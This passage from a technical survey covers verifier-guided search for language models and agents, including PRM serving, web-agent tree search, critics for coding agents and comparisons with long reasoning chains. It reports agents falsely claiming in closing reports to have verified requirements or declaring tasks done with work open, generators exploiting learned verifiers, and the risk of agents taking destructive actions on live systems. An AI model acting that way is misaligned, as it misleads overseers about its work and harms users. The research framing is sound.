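*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured these pauses for a 3B generator with a 7B PRM. With one request at a time and four or eight candidates, median waiting time was about 20% to 55% of total running time. The share was larger on harder problems.

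Speculative execution uses the idle time. When a candidate finishes a step early, the generator starts its next step without waiting for the others. This saves time if the candidate survives the selection, but the work is wasted if it doesn't. With a beam size of four, speculation raised the average number of active candidates per request from about three to six and required two to three times as many verifier calls. Speculation reduced the delay per token when the server was quiet, but with more than eight simultaneous requests, the extra work made the delay longer than without speculation.

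Their system, SpecScale, reduces the wasted work in three ways:

- **Early pruning.** If the search keeps k candidates, the system stops extending a candidate as soon as k others have scored higher. It also ends the selection once k candidates have a perfect score of 1.0.
- **Shared computation.** Candidates that begin with the same text use a single computation until their next tokens differ.
- **Delayed checks.** The system collects requests for the PRM and runs them in larger batches, which use the hardware more efficiently.

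On MATH, with a 7B generator and a 7B PRM on one GPU, SpecScale handled 2.18 times as many requests in a given time as simple speculation and 1.87 times as many as FastTTS, an earlier speculative system. Answer quality stayed about the same. Stopping a candidate that k others have already beaten can't change the selection, but the rule for perfect scores can. If more than k candidates would score 1.0, the system keeps the first k to finish, which favours short steps. An overconfident PRM would make such ties more common.

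## Guiding agents in web and software tasks

An agent is a language model that works through tools such as a browser or a command line. At each step it takes an action, such as clicking a button, editing a file or running a command. The environment then returns an observation, such as a new page or the command's output. A verifier can score actions much as it scores lines of algebra, but searching over actions is harder.

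A verifier has less information to work with in web and software tasks than in mathematics. The text of a partial mathematical solution contains everything that matters for finishing it, whereas a web page shows only a small part of a shop's database, and a terminal shows only what the commands printed. If a command silently changed a configuration file, a verifier that has only the transcript can't check whether the change was right.

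Actions in these tasks also have effects that remain after the search drops a branch. If an agent deletes a file, the file is still missing when beam search moves to another branch, whereas dropping a line of algebra changes nothing else. To try several continuations from the same point, the program must either copy the environment or reset it and replay the earlier actions.

### What a value function estimates for an agent

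In the usual set-up, a run earns 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, with no reward along the way. A state-value function takes the transcript s, which contains the task, the actions so far and the observations, and estimates the final reward. An action-value function, Q(s, a), estimates the final reward if the agent follows s with a proposed action a, before the agent carries out a.

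To compare five actions by state value, the program has to execute all five and evaluate the resulting states. With Q-values, it can compare the five proposed actions first and execute only one.

Many versions also discount the reward by a factor γ for each remaining step, so shorter routes score higher. With γ = 0.99, a success 20 steps away counts as 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. A low score can therefore mean that success is unlikely or that it is far off.

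### Best-first search on a shopping site

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) used a prompted state-value function to guide web agents. One task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a shop's comparison list. Without search, the agent added the first item, returned to the homepage and got lost.

Their method is best-first search. It keeps a list of states still to be judged, called the frontier, and always takes the one with the highest score, however deep it lies in the tree. The main experiments used a maximum depth of 5 actions, a branching factor of 5 and a budget of 20 judged states per search:

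1. The program takes the top state from the frontier and brings the website into that state.
2. GPT-4o looks at the task, the screenshots and the past actions, and judges whether the task is complete (1), incomplete but on the right track (0.5), or failing (0). The state's score is the average of 20 such judgements.
3. The program stops if the score reaches a set threshold or the budget runs out. It then goes to the best state found.
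4. Otherwise, if the path is below the depth limit, the generator proposes an action 20 times. The five most frequent proposals become new branches.
5. The resulting states join the frontier with their parent's score, and the program returns to the first stage.

Here is how the search might go on the canned-fruit task, with invented judgements and a threshold of 0.95.

| Round | State judged | Complete / on track / failing | Score |
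|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start page | 0 / 12 / 8 | 0.30 |
| 2 | First can added | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | First can added, then homepage | 0 / 8 / 12 | 0.20 |
| 4 | First can added, then search for the brand | 2 / 18 / 0 | 0.55 |
| 5 | As in round 4, then a can from another brand added | 3 / 4 / 13 | 0.25 |
| 6 | As in round 4, then a second can from the right brand added | 19 / 1 / 0 | 0.975 |

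After round 2, the frontier contains five states with a score of 0.50 and four with 0.30. In round 3, the program selects one of the five, the homepage, and judges it poor. The homepage's continuations enter the frontier at 0.20, below the other states, so the program backtracks and tries searching for the brand instead. In round 6, the score passes the threshold and the program stops, with 14 of its 20 state evaluations unused.

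To backtrack, the program resets the website and repeats the actions that lead to the chosen state. The browser's back button isn't enough because it can lose typed text and the scroll position. If the program replays every path from the start, judging these six states takes 11 actions, although the solution is only three actions long. Koh and colleagues give new states their parent's score because judging each one immediately would require even more backtracking.

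An unfinished state gets 0.5 if every judgement is "on track", whether the remaining work is easy or hard, so the score is not quite a probability of success. A score above 0.5 requires some judgements that the task is already complete. The value function therefore both ranks unfinished states and recognises finished ones.

### What the search added in 2024

On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on working copies of three websites, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, which need no images, it rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. Without search, GPT-4o scored only 19.8% on VisualWebArena even when allowed up to 30 actions instead of 5.

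Llama-3-70B gained more, from 7.6% to 16.7%, but GPT-4o judged the states. With a weaker open model as the judge, it reached 13.5%, so part of the gain came from the stronger model's judgement.

Koh and colleagues varied the value function on 200 of the tasks, with GPT-4o as the generator:

| Value function | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, no search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, 20 judgements | 30.0% |
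| GPT-4o, 5 judgements | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

The benchmark's check is 0 for every unfinished state, so it can stop the search at the right moment but can't steer it towards promising states. It still gave the best result, which suggests that much of the possible gain from search here came from recognising a completed task, perhaps more than from ranking unfinished states.

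Using the value function to judge states during search worked somewhat better than using the same function only to choose among complete runs. Choosing among complete runs levelled off at about 30% success with seven runs. Search with a budget of five states reached 32.0%, using about as much compute as five runs. The gap is a few tasks out of 200.

Search helped most on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where success rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. On longer tasks, success rose from 10.2% to 14.9%, and many of these tasks could not be completed within the limit of five actions.

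These results are for a 2024 agent, and even then search was not the only way to improve performance. Other WebArena agents, with better page descriptions and instructions, reached up to 45.7% without this kind of search. Newer agent benchmarks have harder and longer tasks. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, 2026) presents 89 command-line tasks, each with its own environment and tests, and reports scores below 65% for frontier agents at the time. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a later set of 70 research workflows, the top listed score is 30.0%, by Claude Opus 5. These scores don't measure how much search would add to agents this strong.

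### When the program can't return to an earlier state

Best-first search works on these websites because they can be reset and respond the same way to the same actions. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) studies a case where neither assumption is safe. Its agent repairs bugs inside a Docker container, an isolated software environment. The paper calls an environment "non-serializable" if its state can't be saved at any moment and restored later.

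Tools for saving running containers exist, but Zainullina and colleagues argue that they can't reliably preserve shared memory and connections between processes. Replaying the commands is slow when they include compiling or running tests. It may also produce a different state, because the result can depend on the time, process scheduling or an outside system. These problems rule out methods such as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which must return to earlier states, and leave two simpler methods.

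**Choosing the next action.** In what Zainullina and colleagues call "1-step lookahead", the generator proposes K actions, a verifier called a critic estimates Q for each, and the agent executes the one with the highest estimate before repeating the process. Despite its name, the method does not simulate future steps. It resembles a beam search that keeps a single run, except that the agent never executes the rejected actions. The extra computation is moderate because most of an agent's tokens are input, and the K proposals share the same long transcript.

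Best-of-N for agents chooses among complete runs. The agent works on the task N times, each time in a fresh environment. The critic scores each run's last action, and the program submits the patch from the top-scoring run.

The two methods combine easily, by using the critic to choose actions within each run and then to choose among the runs.

Choosing actions slightly more accurately could make an agent much more likely to complete a long task. If an agent makes the right decision 95% of the time and can't recover from a wrong one, it completes a task of 30 decisions with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%. At 97% accuracy, the probability is 40%. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so the effect is smaller.

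### Training the critic and the 40.8% result

Zainullina and colleagues collected 6,500 bug reports with known fixes from 2,500 Python repositories, excluding the problems used for evaluation. They started with Qwen2.5-72B as the generator and repeated a cycle in which it tried to fix every bug, tests scored each run 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the researchers fine-tuned it on some of the successful runs. They trained separate critic models on the 80,000 successful and failed runs from these cycles.

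The critic was therefore trained on outputs from the same family of generators that it later guided. Many mathematical PRMs are trained on different generators from the ones they guide, and this mismatch was one suspected cause of their failures.

The main comparison used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. An agent sometimes runs out of room for its transcript before it submits a patch, so the researchers restarted such runs up to ten more times. Restarting raised the Qwen generator's success rate from 16.2% to 22.8% without a critic. The results in the table include these restarts.

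| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Choosing each action | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Choosing among 5 runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both, 5 runs | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Both, 10 runs | 44.1% | not tested |

For the Qwen generator, choosing each action helped about as much as choosing among five runs, and doing both gave most of the sum of the two gains. GPT-4o, which the researchers had not fine-tuned, also improved. Each problem counts for two percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little, but the combined gain of 17 or 18 points with five runs is too large to dismiss.

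On the full SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen generator reached 40.8% with eight candidates per action and 15 runs per problem. That was the highest score for an open-weight model at the time. An earlier Qwen-based system, SWE-Gym, had reached 32.0% by choosing among 32 runs. The two systems used differently trained generators, so choosing actions as well as runs does not explain the whole difference.

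A critic for complete runs can also write out its reasoning. Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* describes one that judges a run ten times and counts how often it judges the run successful. This count replaces the single predicted Q value, but the critic has to write out all ten judgements.

### Tree search and the copying problem

SWE-Search, a 2024 system for repairing code, used MCTS. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), it improved the success rate over generating one run from start to finish. Unlike Zainullina and colleagues' method, which can prevent mistakes only when choosing the next action, SWE-Search can also abandon an approach halfway and restore the earlier code.

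The state that a search needs to restore depends on the task. If an agent only edits source files, version control can restore them. *Returning to Development States* (2026) notes that a saved set of code changes leaves out installed packages, databases and running services. Branching only the conversation is worse because, as *SPROUT* (2026) observes, the agent's transcript then no longer matches its environment. Suppose one branch installs version 2 of a library, and the search returns to an earlier point without removing it. The next branch may pass its tests only because of that installation, which doesn't appear in its own transcript, and the critic then credits that branch for the result.

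Views on whether tree search is possible in terminals have changed as the tools have improved. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) excludes beam search and MCTS from its terminal experiments because it treats the containers as impossible to copy. By November 2026, *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) could copy running tool sessions by letting the copies share memory until one changes it. On chip-design software, copying was 84.1 times faster than the software's own save-and-restore function. Concurrent branches used 31% to 72% less memory, and whole jobs ran up to 9.4 times faster.

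Better software can remove part of the limit that Zainullina and colleagues faced in 2025. Copying states with little compute lets a search visit more of them, but it doesn't make the search's scores more accurate.

### Checklists and other guides for each step

A critic asked only "is this run going well?" has few specific criteria to judge by. Web-Shepherd, a 2025 PRM for web agents, turns the user's instruction into a checklist of subgoals, then scores each action by its progress on the list. For the canned-fruit task, the list might contain finding a first can, adding it, finding another kind from the same brand, and adding that. The action that returns to the homepage completes none of these, so it would score low even though the page looks normal.

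*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) applies a related idea to unfinished coding runs, using a form of beam search. The program extends the best partial runs by a fixed number of turns. A language model then writes scoring criteria for this group of runs, drawing on records of past experience with the task, and each run's score is the weighted average over the criteria. If two runs tie, the model writes more criteria to separate them. The earlier, shorter runs are scored again alongside their continuations to detect extensions that made a run worse.

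A checklist written for the task makes a score easier to inspect, but the score can mislead if the checklist omits a requirement. Checklists also favour visible progress. An agent that runs ten commands to find the cause of a bug may not complete any items, while one that immediately edits the wrong file seems to be ahead.

Some systems use no separately trained critic. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), the generator itself compares candidate actions in terminal tasks before the agent executes one. *TreeFlex* (2026) lets the agent manage the search tree. The agent saves states with short notes, reads the notes from all branches, and decides which state to return to and what to try there. The model's own reasoning replaces the numerical score, so a model that misjudges its progress will also misdirect the search.

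### Evidence against judging unfinished runs

The clearest negative result comes from terminal tasks, in which agents operate a computer through its command line. In *Probe-and-Resume*, Xu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested MCTS with a critic on these tasks, and it did not significantly improve the success rate. The critics ranked different continuations of an unfinished run only modestly better than chance.

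Xu, Ge and colleagues identify two causes. The agent's observations omit parts of the environment that a critic needs, and an unfinished state contains little evidence of whether the run will succeed, even for a critic that sees everything. The second cause seems to matter more before a run ends, since giving critics access to the environment at intermediate states barely improved their rankings.

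*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) supports this with a different experiment. It examined critics trained alongside agents by reinforcement learning, on text-based household tasks and a simulated shop. At many points in a run, the researchers estimated the true value of each action by finishing the run repeatedly, then checked whether the critic ranked the actions correctly. The critic's rankings were less accurate further from the end of the run, and far from the end they were close to chance. These critics were built for training rather than search, but the judgement is equally difficult in both.

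A critic whose rankings are close to chance isn't necessarily poor. Suppose an agent has a 62% chance of success after one action and a 58% chance after another. The transcript may contain no evidence of which action is better, and picking the better one would raise the success rate by only two points over picking at random. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will face many such choices, because few of its actions decide the outcome on their own.

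### Testing a copy when the agent says it is done

Xu, Ge and colleagues therefore propose to consult the critic only when the agent believes it has finished. Their design, Probe-and-Resume, works as follows:

1. The agent works without interruption until it declares the task complete.
2. The program makes a copy of the computer's current state. The critic also gets a copy of the initial state.
3. The critic reads files, changes them and runs commands in the copies, including commands that could cause damage.
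4. If the critic rejects the work, the agent resumes from where it stopped.

Suppose the task is to set up a database that restores itself from a backup after a crash. The transcript shows that the agent wrote a restore script and that the database is running, but this doesn't prove that the script works. The critic can test it in a copy of the environment by deleting the data, forcing a crash and checking whether the database restores itself. A copy of the initial state lets the critic check whether a fault was there before the agent began.

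Such a check has many errors to catch. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed all 45 tasks that one agent set-up, openJiuwen with the model Kimi K3, failed on Terminal-Bench 4. In every closing report, the agent stated that it had verified each requirement. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy and attributed it to something outside its work. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, found that 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, while 219 reached the limit on actions.

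These numbers are also a reason for a critic not to rely on the agent's account. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge that chooses among finished terminal runs without access to their environments. The prompt instructs the judge to separate claims of completion from observed evidence and not to treat the agent's own tests as the real ones, and it warns that later commands can undo earlier successes. A critic with a working copy can inspect the final state directly.

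The precision ceiling still applies to the claims the critic accepts. Resuming rejected runs gives the agent another chance to succeed, but also more chances to get a wrong result past the critic. A wrong rejection does less harm here than in beam search because the agent keeps its work. It loses only time, unless it breaks something while trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

*AgentRewind* (2026) compares continuing from the last state after a rejection with allowing the agent to return to an earlier checkpoint. Continuing suits a small omission, such as a missing file. Rewinding makes more sense if an early decision spoiled everything after it, but it requires a checkpoint from before that decision.

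Judges in other settings also test copies. In *BOXBOX* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, the judge pauses the agent, copies its container, runs hidden tests in the copy, then deletes the copy and returns the verdict and the measured speed. The agent's four-hour clock keeps running during each check, which leaves less time for further work. Unlike a Probe-and-Resume critic, which has to work out what to test, this judge has prepared tests with known answers.

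For phone apps, *ProRe* (2025) repeats the agent's recorded actions on several emulators to recreate the final state, then investigates the emulators in parallel. This avoids the need for a true copy of that state, but replay can again introduce errors. If a repeated tap leads to a different screen, the evaluator examines a state the agent never reached.

### Why the findings differ

The search used by Koh and colleagues and the action selection used by Zainullina and colleagues both relied on judgements of unfinished runs, and both helped. The tree search in the Probe-and-Resume experiments didn't help significantly. Several differences between these settings probably matter, but no study varies them one at a time.

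The web tasks were short, and the screenshots showed most of what the critic needed. For example, a page shows whether two cans are on a comparison list, whereas a terminal doesn't show whether a server will survive a restart. The search on the web tasks also ran for at most five actions, so even its early states were close to the end, where critics do best.

The critics also differed. Koh and colleagues averaged 20 judgements, which raised success on their 200 tasks by 8.5 points compared with a single judgement. Zainullina and colleagues trained their critic on 80,000 runs from closely related generators. A prompted critic without such training may do worse on code.

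The methods also differ in how accurate the scores need to be. Suppose an agent picks a good action 95% of the time, and a single bad action makes the task fail. If the agent instead proposes two actions at each step, and the critic scores the good one higher only 60% of the time when the other is bad, the chance of a good action rises from 95% to 95.95%, and the chance of completing 30 steps rises from 21% to 29%. A critic only slightly better than chance can therefore be useful if it compares alternatives at every step and the agent executes just one. A tree search uses much of its budget executing branches that it later abandons. If its scores don't show which branches to abandon, complete independent runs may be a better use of that budget.

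The agents in the two positive studies were weak by current standards, solving about a fifth of their tasks unaided. Such agents make many obvious mistakes, like returning to the homepage with half the task undone, and a critic can easily catch these. Stronger agents make subtler errors, and their failed attempts often look complete. That would favour one thorough check at the end over frequent brief checks during the task, but this is a conjecture until someone tests the same critic with weak and strong agents on the same tasks.

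### Exploring on real systems

All these experiments took place in environments that researchers could reset or throw away. On a live shopping site, the agent may have placed an order on a branch that the search later abandons. Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive and stops the search from trying them, or fixed rules that put certain pages off limits. They consider destructive actions harder to prevent when the critic chooses among complete runs, because the agent must finish each run, including placing any order, before the critic can score it.

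Choosing among proposed actions avoids the problem of abandoned branches, because the agent executes only the selected action. That action can still be harmful, but the agent executes no more actions than in an ordinary run.

Copying a container duplicates its files and, with the newer tools, its running processes, but not the external systems it connects to, such as a mail server, bank or shared database. A command that sends an email from the copy sends a real email. A critic that runs destructive tests therefore needs a copy with no access to these systems, so it can't test the parts of the work that depend on them.

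*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) uses a language model to simulate candidate runs in shared systems that can't be copied. The model predicts what each action would do. When a prediction is uncertain, the model may look things up in the real environment, but it can't change anything there. For example, it could read a customer's current booking and the cancellation rules before predicting the result of a proposed change. This keeps exploration free of side effects, but the critic scores predicted states, so a wrong prediction can make a harmful action look safe.

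## Verifier-guided search compared with longer single chains

In a long reasoning chain, one model tries ideas, checks results and goes back to fix mistakes, with no outside verifier. Attempt D in the fraction problem, where the model caught and corrected its own slip, is a very short example.

An independent attempt can't build on an earlier one in this way. Suppose a generator makes the slip in attempt B 90% of the time, and each review of its own work finds and repairs the slip 30% of the time. Four independent attempts include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and a verifier still has to pick it out. One attempt followed by three reviews reaches the right answer 69% of the time. But if each review finds and repairs the slip only 2% of the time, the 69% drops to 15%, and four attempts with a good verifier do better.

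Independent attempts also prevent a wrong idea in one from affecting the others. A single chain that misreads the question at the start may use thousands of tokens refining an answer to the wrong problem. Independent attempts can also run at the same time.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A better generator improves both methods, so a comparison should use the same generator for each. It should also account for training, since a model needs special training to write useful long chains and verifier-guided search needs a trained PRM.

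Two methods can generate the same number of tokens but take different amounts of time. Sixteen solutions of 500 tokens and one chain of 8,000 tokens contain the same amount of text. At 50 tokens per second each, the solutions take 10 seconds if they run in parallel, while the chain takes 160. The chain also uses somewhat more compute per token, because the generator has to process more earlier text as the chain grows. But the sixteen solutions also need a verifier to read them. No study described here keeps the generator, training, number of tokens and waiting time all equal.

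### Revising answers in sequence

Snell and colleagues came close to this comparison in their experiments with revision. Prompting existing models to correct their own mistakes had mostly failed, so they fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* to revise its answers. They sampled 64 answers to each training question and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They preferred wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit its previous attempt instead of starting again.

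At inference time, the model generates each new answer with up to four of its most recent answers in context, but the sequence can continue for much longer. In sequences of 64 answers, the share of correct answers rose gradually and continued to rise well after the fourth revision.

With the naive approach, the model also turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones. Its training sequences contained only wrong answers before the last one, so none included a previous answer that should be left unchanged.

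A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each revision repairs a wrong answer with probability g and spoils a right one with probability l. After many revisions, the share of correct answers settles at

g / (g + l).

If g is 10% and l is 38%, the share settles at 21% however long the sequence becomes. If l falls to 5%, it settles at 67%. The sequence may still contain a correct answer even when the last one is wrong. Snell and colleagues therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose from the whole sequence, so a method meant to let the model correct itself again relies on an outside selector.

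They then compared N sequential revisions with N independent answers from the same fine-tuned model. Revision was slightly better with either selector, though it takes longer because each revision has to wait for the one before.

One long sequence suited easy problems, and several shorter ones suited hard problems. With several sequences, the verifier picked the best answer from each and then the best of those.

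Revision and search gave much the same results against a model about 14 times larger, with the smaller model ahead on easy problems or under light use. The larger model answered each question once, always taking the most probable next token, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do with search or revision.

### A reasoning-trained model against search

Liu and colleagues compared search directly with models trained to reason at length. All the models in this table have about 7 billion parameters, and AIME 2024 has 30 problems.

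| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search with a 7B PRM | 88.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search with a 72B PRM | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL, one attempt | 82.4% | 26.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one attempt | 92.4% | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with search | 95.2% | 83.3% |

DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800,000 reasoning samples produced with its much larger model R1. Using a single chain, the distilled model scored 1.4 points higher on MATH-500 than search with the 72B PRM, and it solved 19 AIME problems compared with 11 for search. The search could use up to 256 solutions and a verifier ten times the generator's size.

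The two generators were trained differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of a long chain. Training on mathematics alone can't explain the gap, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematical model of the same size, solved only four AIME problems in a single attempt. But the distilled model learned from examples generated by a 671-billion-parameter model, and these may have taught it new mathematical techniques as well as the habit of checking its work. Someone who can download the distilled model doesn't have to pay for that training, and it is clearly the better choice for them.

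Search did better against models without such a strong teacher. SimpleRL, which learned to reflect on its own work through reinforcement learning on only 8,000 examples, scored lower than search on both benchmarks. This was a small early experiment, so it is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve at scale.

Poor selection by the PRM partly explains the search result on AIME. As the budget grew, coverage rose a lot but accuracy rose only moderately, so the short attempts included correct solutions that the PRM did not select. A better verifier would narrow the gap between search and the distilled model.

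In the last row of the table, search also improves a model that already writes long chains, by six AIME problems. The step scores may have contributed little to this gain, since DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 gives the same 83.3% for a plain majority vote over 64 chains from this model.

Liu and colleagues also claim that the distilled 7B model with search beats R1 with less inference compute. In their own results, the small model wins only on AIME, where R1 scored 79.8%, a difference of about one problem. On MATH-500, R1 was ahead at 97.3%. They estimate 8.15 × 10¹⁷ operations for the small model and 4.03 × 10¹⁸ for R1. For R1, they assume that the model uses all 671 billion parameters for every token, but it activates only about 37 billion. With that correction, R1 needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a quarter of the small model's figure.

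### A theorem about feedback

In practice, imitating a strong model's chains can beat searching with a PRM. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove a result that seems at first to contradict this.

Two kinds of method teach a base model to use up to H tokens per problem. A verifier-free method trains the model to imitate n correct solutions from an expert. A verifier-based method trains it on n of its own solutions, each with a score. The methods differ in what the model learns from, and with either one the model may or may not have a verifier when it answers questions.

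Reinforcement learning against an answer checker therefore counts as verifier-based. R1 was trained this way, so it is verifier-based even though it answers with a single chain and no outside judge. Best-of-N and beam search with a learned verifier are also verifier-based. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned by imitation, so it is verifier-free. The theorem doesn't compare long chains with search, and both groups include models that write long chains.

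The score in the theorem rewards speed as well as correctness. A solution earns nothing until it reaches the right answer, then one point for every token remaining in the budget. With a budget of H = 1,000 tokens, a solution that succeeds at token 600 earns about 400 points.

The result depends on two properties of the base model:

- Heterogeneity means that its correct solutions to the same problem differ widely in how many tokens they take. An imitator that sees a mixture of fast and slow solutions has difficulty learning which decisions matter.
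- Anti-concentration means that the model has a reasonable chance of writing a solution clearly better than its own average. A method that receives scores can find such solutions and make them more likely.

The expert also must not strongly prefer solutions that the base model almost never writes. Under these conditions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the imitator scores at least H/√n points below the best such expert in the worst case. A simple verifier-based method scores at most H/n points below that expert. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to H, the first gap grows like √H and the second stays constant.

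With H and n both at 10,000, that is about 100 points against 1. At a million each, it is about 1,000 against 1. The guaranteed gap therefore widens in points, as the paper emphasises, but it shrinks from 1% to 0.1% of the maximum score, which is about H. The theorem doesn't guarantee a growing difference in the share of problems solved, although Setlur and colleagues argue that at large budgets the better method must also solve new problems.

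Anti-concentration is the more demanding condition on hard problems. On MATH, about a quarter of the base model's correct solutions were fast enough to meet it, so the chance of a good enough solution was roughly a quarter of the model's solve rate. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, that chance is 0.25%, which makes the guarantee for the verifier-based method 400 times looser.

The theorem assumes that the expert stays close to the base model, so it doesn't conflict with the distilled model's success. R1 is much stronger and can write solutions a 7B model would almost never produce. Imitating R1 gives the small model knowledge that a verifier can't extract from the small model's own attempts.

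Setlur and colleagues tested the theory with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on MATH. For the verifier-free method, they joined wrong solutions and a final correct one into a single text and trained the model to imitate it, much like the revision sequences above. The verifier-based method was best-of-N with an outcome reward model. Best-of-N needed an eighth of the inference compute and, in a separate test, a sixth of the training data.

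They also tested s1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Budget forcing makes s1 reason for a set number of tokens. With the same number of tokens, best-of-N over short solutions (512 tokens on MATH-500 and 1,024 on AIME) was more accurate than budget forcing. This is evidence that many short attempts can beat one long chain when the model producing the chain learned only by imitation.

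Imitation did better on problems where the base model's solutions were all similar in length. The model could copy the expert accurately on these problems, while best-of-N suffered from verifier errors and sometimes had no correct candidate to choose. In an artificial task with a small GPT-2 model, reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until the token budget became large, when the learned verifier became less accurate and the model began to exploit it.

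The verifiers in these experiments scored whole solutions, so none of the experiments used a PRM. Setlur and colleagues leave the comparison between outcome and step rewards to later work. They also note that training at contexts above about 32,000 tokens was too expensive to study, so their results don't cover the lengths at which many newer models reason.

### Judging chains that contain false starts

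DeepSeek's report on R1 lists PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to decide whether a given step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. When a learned PRM supplied the reward in training, the generator learned to exploit it, and retraining the PRM took more compute.

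Tree search was difficult because text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves. Limiting how far each branch could extend left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value function that guided the search was also hard to train, so the model couldn't keep improving by learning from its own searches.

These failures concern training. The same report says that, at inference time, a PRM can still rerank answers or guide a search, and tree search can help if its value function is trained in advance. Its case against PRMs was that they helped too little in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra compute. Later researchers often cite the report as evidence against PRMs in general, which is a broader claim than the report makes.

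The difficulty of defining a step also affects inference. A long chain contains guesses, abandoned approaches and remarks such as "wait, that can't be right". A PRM that learned to find the first error will give a chain low scores from its first false start onward, even if the model corrects the mistake two lines later.

The damage is greater in a guided search because the program may delete the chain before the model repairs it. Suppose a model makes a false start in 80% of its chains and recovers in 90% of those. A verifier that deletes every chain with an error would discard the 72% of all chains that would have recovered. A value function should penalize such mistakes less, but its training labels come from many completions of each partial chain, and each completion may run to thousands of tokens.

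The earlier experiments are consistent with this. Full beam search did worse than best-of-64 with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and HSRM ranked Qwen3's solutions better when it skipped the reasoning chain. Gambit did improve on voting, but it allowed branching only after the chains had grown long.

So far, PRMs have worked better with long chains when used to score the finished answer, or to intervene only after much evidence has accumulated. A PRM trained on chains with corrected mistakes could do better, but it would need labels that distinguish an abandoned error from one that affects the answer.

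### Using a verifier to control revision

Long chains and outside verifiers can also work together. In the revision calculation, each round of revision repaired 10% of wrong answers and damaged 38% of right ones, so the share of correct answers settled at 21%. Suppose a verifier compares each revision with the original and accepts 90% of the repairs but only 20% of the damaging changes. The effective rates become 9% and 7.6%, and the share of correct answers settles at 54%. The verifier multiplies the odds of being correct by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, as in the formula for the precision ceiling.

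A PRM can apply this idea to a whole population of solutions:

1. The generator writes N complete solutions, and the PRM scores their steps.
2. If a few solutions hold most of the total score, the program draws a new population in which high-scoring solutions are more likely to appear. A cap on copies stops one solution from taking over.
3. The generator revises each solution with the PRM's comments on its steps, and occasionally tries a different approach.
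4. The program always accepts a revision with a higher score. It accepts one with a lower score with probability (new score / old score)^(1/T), where T is a temperature.
5. After several rounds, the program chooses the answer by weighted best-of-N.

With T = 1, a revision that lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.3 has a 50% chance of replacing the original, and one that lowers it to 0.03 has a 5% chance. Because lower-scoring revisions are sometimes accepted, a solution that the PRM has underrated has some chance of surviving.

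The method resembles particle filtering, but the particles are complete solutions. The PRM's input therefore includes the end of each argument, and a rejected revision wastes only compute. The main danger is still an error that the PRM consistently scores too high. Resampling copies solutions that contain the error, revisions that remove it are likely to score lower, and the final vote uses the same scores.

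### Generating, checking and repairing proofs

Olympiad proofs suit such hybrids because they have no short final answer to vote on, and a proof with one gap may need only a local repair. The systems that do best on them use verifiers that write an analysis of a proof and then grade the whole proof, so these verifiers are not strictly PRMs. However, their analyses do point to particular faulty steps, which the generator can then repair.

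*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) starts by generating 64 proofs of each problem and checking each proof 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grade and revises them in repeated rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to mathematicians who assessed its highest-scoring proofs. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the others, the generator usually identified real faults in its own proof, even when it couldn't fix them.

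*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives the settings for a similar pipeline with a 30-billion-parameter model. The model writes 128 proofs and 64 checks of each, selects the best 32 proofs, and pairs each with eight of its checks, preferring the most critical ones. It then writes four refined proofs and repeats the process, stopping after eight rounds, or earlier if the average grade is nearly perfect. The first round needs 128 × 64 = 8,192 checks. If each selected proof yields four new ones, every round is as large as the first, and eight rounds need 65,536 checks for one problem.

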